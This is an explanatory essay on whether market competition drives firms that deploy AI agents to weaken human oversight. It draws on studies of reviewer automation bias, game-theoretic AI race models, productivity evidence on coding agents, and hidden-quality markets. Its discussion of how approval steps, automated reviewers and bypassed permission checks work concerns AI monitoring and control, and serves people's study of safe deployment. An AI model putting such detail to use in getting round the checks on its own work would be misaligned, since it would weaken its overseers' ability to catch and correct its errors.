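It is less clear that using AI destroys skills people already have. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that left most of the writing to them. Students who used the agent built a more accurate game but understood their own code much less well, and those who auto-accepted its edits tended to understand less. This shows that people learn less about code they didn't write, not that they forget what they already knew. Learning less is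 still a problem for anyone who has to check the code.

Studies in medicine test this more directly, but their results conflict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced an AI aid, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study only compared results before and after the change, so a difference in the patients could also explain the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used such an aid, and found no loss of skill once they stopped.

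Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to design oversight around the reviewer's limits. They suggest requiring approval only for decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions for review, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Airport security already works somewhat like this. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that professional screeners, who must train and take tests every six months, kept high detection rates with or without an automated aid. But the study compared them with novices, so it can't show how much of their success came from the testing.

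Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people are poor safeguards when they have to answer endless approval prompts. Unlike Anthropic, they conclude that automated checks may catch more problems today but leave people less able to step in when the checks fail.

### Dropping a ritual, moving review and removing it

Ending an approval step that catches almost nothing reduces safety very little, although it may leave the organisation without someone to blame for mistakes. A manager can check how much a step catches by planting a few bad requests and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

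When review moves to a better point, a person still makes the important judgements. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. People could also review the agent's plan, since users already push back on plans.

Moving all review to the end is riskier. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors in finished code, and in 79% of the cases where they failed, they were confident or very confident that the code was right. They did better in the second half, after seeing the results of their earlier work, so feedback may help. But reviewing finished work can't undo a leaked password or a payment to a fraudster.

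An organisation removes review when nobody makes those judgements any more and no adequate check replaces them. Usage figures rarely distinguish this from the milder changes. If a programmer turns off the prompts, the session is recorded as having no approvals, whether the programmer studies every plan or never looks at the result.

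## When does competition lower safety, and when does it raise it?

Competition tends to lower safety when firms win business by cutting safeguards and outsiders rarely notice the cuts. It can raise safety when a careless firm pays for its own accidents and loses customers to careful rivals. Most work on this question uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. These models use invented numbers, so they can show which conditions matter but not which of them real firms face.

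Suppose the two shops that use the same refund agent each earn $50,000 a month when both have an employee approve refunds. If only one drops approval, it earns $60,000 and its rival earns $30,000. If both drop it, fraud and complaints leave each with $40,000. Each shop earns more by dropping approval, whatever the other does, but if both drop it, each earns $10,000 less than if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma disappears if complaints cut the earnings of a shop that drops approval alone from $60,000 to $45,000, because a shop whose rival keeps approval then earns more by keeping it too.

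### How likely must discovery be?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, and several later papers extend its model. Two players compete over many rounds. In each round they share a benefit *b* from the market in proportion to their speed. A safe player pays a cost *c* and works at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids the cost and works at a higher speed, *s*. With probability *p*, others discover that a player was unsafe, and that player earns nothing that round.

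The table shows what one player earns in one round when *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5.

| Chance of discovery | Both safe | Safe, with an unsafe rival | Unsafe, with a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *p*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *pb* − *c* | (1 − *p*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p*²)*b*/2 |
| *p* = 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| *p* = 0.6 | 1 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
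| *p* = 0.8 | 1 | 2.52 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

If no one can discover unsafe play, two safe players split the 4 and each lose 1 by being safe, leaving each with 1. Two unsafe players get 2 each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, it does 1.5 of every 2.5 units of work, so it takes 2.4. The safe player takes the other 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after the same loss of 1. If others catch only one player being unsafe, its rival takes the whole 4.

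Against a safe rival, a player earns more by being unsafe if 2.4(1 − *p*) > 1, where *p* is the chance of discovery. This holds when *p* is below about 0.58. Against an unsafe rival, the condition is 2(1 − *p*²) > 0.6 + 2.4*p*, which holds when *p* is below about 0.43. Being unsafe therefore earns more whatever the rival does if *p* is below about 0.43, and being safe always earns more if *p* is above about 0.58. Between these values, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a careful firm and a careless one can coexist.

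These thresholds depend heavily on the cost of safety, *c*. Lowering *c* from 1 to 0.5 reduces them to 0.30 and about 0.38. Removing the speed advantage entirely, with *c* still at 1, reduces them only to about 0.37 and 0.50. In this example, a firm may drop approval to save wages even if doing so would win it no customers.

The table also shows that a race to be unsafe doesn't always hurt the racers. With no chance of discovery, two unsafe players earn twice as much as two safe ones. Any losers are customers or bystanders, whose losses the table leaves out. A rule that raised safety would then help these outsiders but reduce the players' earnings, so the players would probably resist it.

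At *p* = 0.6, competition instead produces more safety than the players would choose together. They would earn 1.28 each if both were unsafe and only 1 each if both were safe, but each player still does best to be safe, because a safe player takes the whole market whenever others discover that its rival is unsafe. With these figures, this happens when *p* is between about 0.58 and 0.71.

### When carelessness can ruin a firm

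The players themselves face a dilemma once unsafe work puts all their gains at risk. In the full model, the first player to finish the race wins a large prize, but a player who is always unsafe has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its gains.

Suppose the prize is so large that the earnings from each round hardly matter, and that it is worth 100 per round to a player who wins alone at the safe speed. Two safe players finish together and get 50 each. An unsafe player finishes in two thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 per round, but loses it if there is a setback. If *r* is 0.5, an unsafe player facing a safe one expects 75, and the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe players expect 37.5 each. Both would do better if they were both safe, but a player who switches to safety alone gets nothing.

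More generally, when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, the players are better off if everyone is safe. Han and colleagues assume that players tend to copy whoever earns more, and find that this favours safety only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, the dilemma therefore covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78. At lower risks, the players gain from being unsafe even after counting the setbacks, and at higher risks the danger is usually enough to keep them safe. Adding more players extends the dilemma to higher risks, because one unsafe player is enough to take the prize from everyone else.

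If the prize is a long way off, the earnings from each round matter more. Han and colleagues find that under some conditions in this slower race, players are too cautious, and they recommend encouraging risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the players' own payoffs, so their recommendation doesn't apply where customers bear much of the harm.

### From developers to deployers

Han and colleagues were writing about developers, but the slower race describes most deployers fairly well. A shoe shop competes for this month's customers, with no finish line. For a shop, *b* is the business available, *c* is the wages of the people who check refunds, *s* reflects the appeal of faster service, and *p* is the chance that customers find out that nobody is checking refunds. We can't tell from the model how large *s* or *p* is in practice.

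Some of the model's assumptions fit deployers badly. It assumes a fixed market size, so it ignores any new business that agents bring in. It also assumes that a firm caught being unsafe loses only one round of earnings, while a real scandal may drive customers away for years. Han and colleagues found that a longer punishment has much the same effect as a higher chance of discovery, so that assumption is easy to correct for. A more important limitation is that firms can only be safe or unsafe, so the model can't represent a firm that saves money by replacing approvals with other controls that work just as well.

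In the basic model, every player is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated networks in which a few players have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe play was much less common in these networks than in the basic model. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole field by targeting a few well-connected firms. This is encouraging for anyone hoping that one prominent firm can shift a norm, but the result comes only from simulations.

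*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private inspectors to the race model to detect unsafe firms, and compares ways for a government to pay them. Paying a bounty for each unsafe firm they catch works badly because firms behave well when inspection is good, so good inspectors earn few bounties and stop investing in better methods. It works better to pay inspectors by default and withhold the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

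### When competition makes deployers safer

The most direct model of deployers points toward a race to the top. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies several firms that buy access to the same AI model and compete to sell similar products. Each firm can spend money to reduce its agent's accidents, for example by collecting more training data. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

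This happens because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Suppose two shops sell close substitutes to 10 million potential customers, and each has costs of 50 cents per unit, including the cost of accidents. Either can spend $90,000 on a safer agent, which cuts its costs to 45 cents per unit. Under Tsoy's profit formula, with customers who value their first unit at $1 and a similarity of 0.8 between the products, the investment brings in about $115,000 if the rival doesn't invest and $108,000 if it does. Both amounts exceed $90,000, so both shops invest. But part of each shop's gain would have come from the other's customers, so when both invest, each earns only $67,000 more before subtracting the $90,000. Both shops end up with safer agents but $23,000 less profit than at the start.

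Tsoy's model and Han and colleagues' race model produce different results largely because they rest on different assumptions about safety. In Tsoy's model, safety lowers a firm's costs by preventing accidents the firm would have to pay for. In the race model, safety costs money and slows the firm down. Better training and testing are closer to the kind of safety in Tsoy's model, while having a person approve each action is closer to the kind in the race model. Competition could therefore push the same shop both to buy a more reliable agent and to stop checking the agent's work.

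Tsoy's result also depends on deployers, rather than their customers, bearing the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or penalties. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad advice about cancelling a booking, and leaves out catastrophes. Even for these errors, the developer may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees.

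### Close rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0, a rival's success is as good as their own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

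Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or accepts defeat, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. Halving enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.8.

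Firms can reduce enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gave half of these profits to causes that every firm valued as much as its own profits, enmity would in effect halve. In the example above, that would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

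More rivals usually increase the danger, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. More information about capabilities can also increase it. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
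| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, so it is less tempted to make one. A leader has a strong reason to cut safety if it knows a rival is close, and less reason if it knows it is far ahead. But a leader can't become more than fully safe, so the safety gained when it knows its lead is large doesn't make up for the safety lost when it knows its lead is small.

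However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risks, and they are less likely to win a crowded race. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) also finds danger in larger numbers, showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

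Most deployers are in a milder race, since several shops can prosper at once and one shop's faulty agent doesn't ruin the others. They may still be more tempted to cut safeguards when a rival is close and losing would hurt them badly. Armstrong and colleagues warn only about the danger of knowing who is ahead. Knowing who is careful encourages safety in Han and colleagues' model, because a higher chance that carelessness will be discovered makes safety the better strategy.

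### When restraint can last

Even information about who is ahead can improve safety when firms have time to respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two AI firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if either firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome Fudenberg and Koh find. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can be stable.

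Norms matter in the intermediate case because each firm does what it expects the other to do, so two industries with the same costs and risks could settle into opposite habits. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react later, which helps explain why openness looks more dangerous there.

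Askell and colleagues express the problem in terms of trust. A firm compares what it expects to gain from cooperating and from cheating, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. In the race for a large prize described earlier, a setback risk of 0.5 makes cheating the better choice however much the firm trusts its rival. At a risk of 0.7, the firm should cooperate if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will. At 0.9, it needs to be only 18% sure.

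The other four of the five factors change how much trust a firm needs. At a risk of 0.7, two safe firms get 50 each. If only one firm is safe, it gets nothing and its unsafe rival expects 45. If both are unsafe, each expects 22.5. The table shows the effect of changing one of these payoffs by 10.

| Factor | Example of a change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 82% |
| Larger shared gains | Two safe firms get 60 each | 60% |
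| Smaller gain from cheating | A lone unsafe firm expects 35 | 60% |
| Smaller loss from being safe alone | A safe firm with an unsafe rival gets 10 | 71% |
| Larger shared losses | Two unsafe firms expect 12.5 each | 71% |

Customers who pay more for a safe product increase the gains firms share when they all choose safety, and protect a firm that is safe when its rivals are not. Liability reduces the gain from cheating. Regulation can do the same with fines, or can forbid the unsafe choice. Askell and colleagues also point out that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves, and that firms cooperate more easily when they meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later. Repeated contact should help shops that have competed for years more than AI companies that expect one decisive breakthrough.

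### What people do in a race game

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* how people behave in a game like this. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, and the payoffs were those in the *p* = 0 row of the first table. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

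Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would be safer at 90%. The data also didn't support their prediction that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their unsafe choices.

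In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. This suggests that people respond to large differences in risk, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

In an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This would be expected if careless behaviour spreads from firm to firm, but players in the same pair may have behaved alike for other reasons. In another unplanned analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

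The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p-value 0.048) and not significant in another (p-value 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

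Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. The players were also strangers competing for a few pounds. They had no customers to lose, no regulator to answer to and no colleagues to object, and their unsafe choices risked only their own winnings. A manager deciding whether to drop approvals faces most of those pressures and may also be risking other people's money.

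In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), seven language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. These rates may be weak evidence of strategy, because another, smaller model tested on the game recalled the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to work out how a move changed the state of the race.

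## Does giving agents more autonomy give a firm an edge?

Agents help many programmers produce more code, but nobody has shown that firms gain much by supervising those agents less. People often treat three separate claims as one: that AI makes a firm more productive, that agents help more than chatbots do, and that agents help most when people supervise them less. A firm can buy agents and still have its staff check their work closely, so only a gain from reduced supervision would give a careless firm an edge over a careful one that uses the same agents.

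### From a slowdown to a probable speed-up

The best-known evidence against AI tools comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

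That trial used models from the first half of 2025, and METR (2026) has since tried to update the result. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. If people submit only the tasks where AI helps least, the measured effect will be small however useful the tools are. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but METR doesn't have a reliable figure to replace it.

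Speedups on individual tasks can also overstate productivity gains. Using transcripts from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code made the tasks people used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster, but the analyst who made the estimate believes the true productivity gain is much lower. In an example from a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes. Building it without AI would have taken many hours, but the researcher might never have done so.

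### Agents and finished code

Other studies count finished work instead of timing tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent. It counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a team has accepted into its shared code.

The researchers estimated what adopters would have produced without the agents from the output of engineers who never used either one. Adopters were engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data to capture how the two groups' output moved together. For example, if adopters had usually merged 120 pull requests for every 100 merged by non-users, and non-users merged 100 a day after 5 January, the model would predict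 120 a day from adopters. Anything above that would count as the effect of the agents. Over the next 16 weeks, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

This method accounts for anything that affects both groups, such as a holiday, but not for a change that affected only the adopters. Engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI when colleagues used it, so adopters may have clustered in teams that happened to have a busy spring. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also ran the model as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and the difference was close to zero (−1.1%). The adopters were not already pulling ahead, then, but something else could still have changed for them in January.

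As a second check, the researchers compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. This comparison controls for differences between engineers, but they probably use a coding agent more in weeks when they have more code to write.

All these engineers already had AI assistance in their code editors, so the 24% is evidence that agents add something beyond what older AI tools provide. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. They work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents.

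A study of the code editor Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a larger effect. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), organisations that used Cursor's agent by default merged 39% more pull requests, and did not reverse significantly more of their changes soon afterwards. But the comparison covered 24 organisations that used Cursor and only eight that didn't. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, several studies, including Agarwal, He and Vasilescu's *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), found large early gains that shrank within months, although the gain at Microsoft lasted for the whole 16 weeks.

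The best-controlled evidence from outside programming comes from advertising. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an agent made 50% more ads per worker, with better text but worse images. People who delegated more to the agent produced better text, but their ads were more alike. The experiment randomised who people worked with but not how much they delegated, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of delegating more than about the effects of working with an agent.

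### What less supervision adds

The most direct figure on supervision comes from Anthropic, which reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions for them, ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and the people who chose it may already have been the most productive users. The other users didn't all review actions carefully either, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks bypassed.

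The figure's size is another reason to doubt it. Microsoft's engineers gained about 24% from adopting an agent at all, and it would be surprising if removing the approval prompts added as much again.

Anthropic could run a much better test with data it probably has. In August it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on the Team plan but left it optional on the Enterprise plan. If output then rose on the Team plan but not the Enterprise plan, that would be good evidence that the setting itself makes people more productive. The gain would still come from replacing human approval with an automated check, rather than from removing checks altogether.

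The gain could plausibly be large because a more autonomous agent can keep working while people are away. An approval takes seconds when the user is at the keyboard, but an agent that asks a question at seven in the evening may wait until nine the next morning. Anthropic says that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished pull requests in the morning. Running several agents at once has a similar benefit, and METR thinks it may explain some of the larger time savings among its own staff. In both cases, people can still review the results before anyone uses them.

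In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closest to comparing levels of supervision. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and counted commits, the small saved changes that make up a project.

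Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to about 180%. For a developer who once made 10 commits a week, the agents that work alongside the developer would raise the number from 14 to 24, while the agents that work alone would raise it from 24 to 28, or by about a sixth. People still had to review the work of the agents that work alone before merging it. The adoption data end in December 2025, and newer models may be better at working alone.

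Some of these increases may come from developers adopting a tool just as they get busier. Developers who started using Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, were making 23% more commits months later. That increase is much smaller than the effect of the agents overall, but not much smaller than the extra effect of unattended agents.

### A more autonomous product at Perplexity

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Perplexity's Search product with its more autonomous agent, Computer. The researchers found 10,000 cases where the same person sent almost the same opening request to both. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that Computer cut the time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36.

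The 269 minutes is mostly an estimate of how long someone with only Search would take to do by hand what Computer did, and nobody timed people doing the tasks. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity. It also points out that the study judged quality by whether users complained or tried again, so a polished but wrong answer could count as a success. It contrasts the study with one from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, in which automating work with AI slowed people down by 17.7% once they had checked the results.

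The Perplexity estimates still help separate the value of an agent from the value of running it without oversight. The 36 minutes includes 26 minutes of work by Computer and 10 minutes of human oversight, a figure the researchers assumed. Without oversight, the time saved would rise only from 87% to 90%. Yang's summary, also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that oversight could take 24 times as long before Computer stopped saving time. By these estimates, a firm that oversees the agent would still get nearly all of its benefit.

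More autonomy could still lower costs. If a worker does something else while the agent runs, those 10 minutes are the task's only labour cost, and cutting them could look attractive to a firm with thousands of such tasks a day.

Computer also asks its users more questions than Search does. It paused for the user in 38% of sessions, including 24.2% in which it asked for approval, while Search paused in 0.8%. A more capable product can do far more work by itself and still consult people more often, so the study provides little evidence of what firms would gain by turning those requests off.

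### Why a fast step can leave the whole process slow

Even large gains in one kind of work may not give a firm much of an edge. Suppose a software team can write 10 changes a week, review 12 and test 14, so it ships 10. If agents triple the number it can write to 30, the team ships only 12, a fifth more than before, because it can't review more than that.

The team now has a reason to drop review. If it does, it ships 14 changes a week, a further gain of about 17%, and testing becomes the bottleneck. But suppose that reviewed changes all work and one in seven unreviewed changes is broken. The team is then back to 12 working changes a week, with two broken ones to clean up. Dropping a human check therefore raises output only up to the next bottleneck, and only if the check was catching few mistakes.

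Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in real projects. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose only 50%, and releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise.

They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at 0 it can't. In a standard economic model with two inputs, making one of them unlimited multiplies output by at most (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), where *s* is that input's share of spending and *σ* is the elasticity. If writing code were half the cost of software, unlimited free code would double output at an elasticity of 0.5, but raise it by only about 26% at 0.25.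 The limit would rise if AI could also do more of the reviewing, which is one reason firms may want to automate review.

### Few firms see large gains yet

Surveys of whole firms find much smaller effects than studies of programmers. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI at their firms. About 69% of the firms used it, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

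Most of those three years came before agents could do much real work, and the executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week. So the survey is good evidence that AI in general had not yet changed most firms, but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment, which gave a second measure of the productivity gain. If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 1% and left staff numbers unchanged, the second measure is 1%, even if the same executive says output per worker rose by 3%. By the second measure, the average gain in 2025 was 0.6%, and the gains executives perceived were consistently larger.

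Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue. The gains executives perceived for 2025 were close to those implied by their revenue and staffing forecasts for 2026, which fits that explanation. But the forecasts came from the same executives, who may be optimistic. METR found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Competition could also produce the gap. If every firm uses AI to cut its costs and then its prices, customers get much of the benefit and revenue per worker may hardly rise.

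This last possibility means small average gains don't rule out a race. A firm that refused to use agents might still lose customers to cheaper rivals, even if none of those rivals ended up more profitable. Perceived gains can matter too, because a manager who believes approvals are holding the firm back may drop them whether or not they are.

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) matched 1,296 listed companies that repeatedly told investors they were using AI with similar companies that had not. Before late 2022, revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at the companies that reported using AI. Since then it has grown about 1.6 points faster. This is an early hint of a change, but the result is only marginally significant, and companies that tell investors they use AI don't necessarily use it well. None of these studies of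 firms compares close supervision of AI with light supervision.

### How reliable must an agent be?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using, which would hold firms back. How strong this argument is depends on how often agents fail, which is changing quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

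A firm that delivered such projects without checking them would still disappoint its clients more than half the time. Suppose it can buy a $50 check that catches every failure. The table shows how much a failure must cost the firm for the check to be worth buying.

| Agent's success rate | Failures per 1,000 projects | Loss per failure at which a $50 check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 975 | $51 |
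| 41.3% (best agent, November 2026) | 587 | $85 |
| 95% | 50 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | $50,000 |

The past year's enormous progress has barely changed the case for checking this kind of work, but further progress could change it much more. At a success rate of 95%, a firm would save money by skipping the check unless each failure cost it more than $1,000. The index consists of whole projects that are hard even for professionals, so agents have probably reached that rate already on many simpler tasks.

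### When the market punishes errors

Errors did hold back Klarna, the payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant for most enquiries.

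This supports Narayanan and Kapoor up to a point. Klarna's customers could tell when they got poor service, and Klarna could lose their business. But the company took more than a year to change course, and it responded by offering people an alternative to the AI, not necessarily by supervising the AI more closely. PPC Land also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost and unclear value. Even if the forecast is right, it supports the argument only if the badly controlled projects are the ones that fail.

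Firms face little market penalty for minor errors. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps never reach even a modest audience. Developers who publish an app that nobody wants lose little if an agent wrote most of it, so they have little reason to be more careful next time. This is mostly harmless, and supervising such work closely would be a waste.

The argument fails more seriously when someone other than the firm bears the loss. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month, each for $80. It wrongly pays ten of them and wrongly refuses another ten. The wrong payments cost the shop $800. The wrong refusals save it $800, minus whatever it loses when those customers complain or shop elsewhere. A manager who watches only profits will quickly correct the wrong payments but may never look into the wrong refusals. Competition would then reduce only the wrong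 payments.

Some of the people harmed by agents' mistakes are not customers. A company whose agent screens job applications may reject a good candidate and hire another who is just as good. The company loses nothing, and the rejected candidate is unlikely to find out why. Unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for such mistakes, a more careful rival gains no advantage by avoiding them.

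## Can buyers tell a careful deployment from a careless one?

Buyers mostly can't. They may notice that a company's agent is slow or often wrong, but they rarely know whether anyone checks its work or what it would do in an unusual situation. This makes it hard for a careful firm to charge more than a careless one. Publishing safety information has helped in some other industries but backfired in others, because firms manipulated the figures or customers preferred a lax seller.

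### When good sellers leave the market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Its main example was used cars, because owners know much more about a car's faults than buyers do. The same reasoning applies to a bookkeeping service that uses AI agents to pay its clients' bills.

Suppose a careful service has a person check the large payments. It costs $80 a month per client to run, and clients would value it at $100 if they knew about the check. A careless service costs $40 to run and is worth $50, because of its mistakes. If clients can't tell the two apart and half of all services are careful, they will pay at most the average value, $75. Careful services lose $5 a month on each client at that price, so they close or drop the check. Clients then learn to expect carelessness and pay no more than $50. As a result, nobody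 can buy the careful service, even though it is worth $20 more than it costs.

With these figures, careful services can cover their costs only if they make up at least 60% of the market. Even a market like that may not last, because a bookkeeping service can change its quality much more easily than a used car's owner can change the car's. If 90% of services are careful, clients will pay $95. Any one service could then drop the check and save $40 a month per client without lowering its price.

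Akerlof also described ways around the problem, including guarantees and brand names. A bookkeeping service could promise to repay any money its agent sends to the wrong place, which would be expensive for a careless firm. But a guarantee covers only the mistakes that clients discover, and a small firm may not have enough money to cover a large loss.

### Rare failures are the hardest to see

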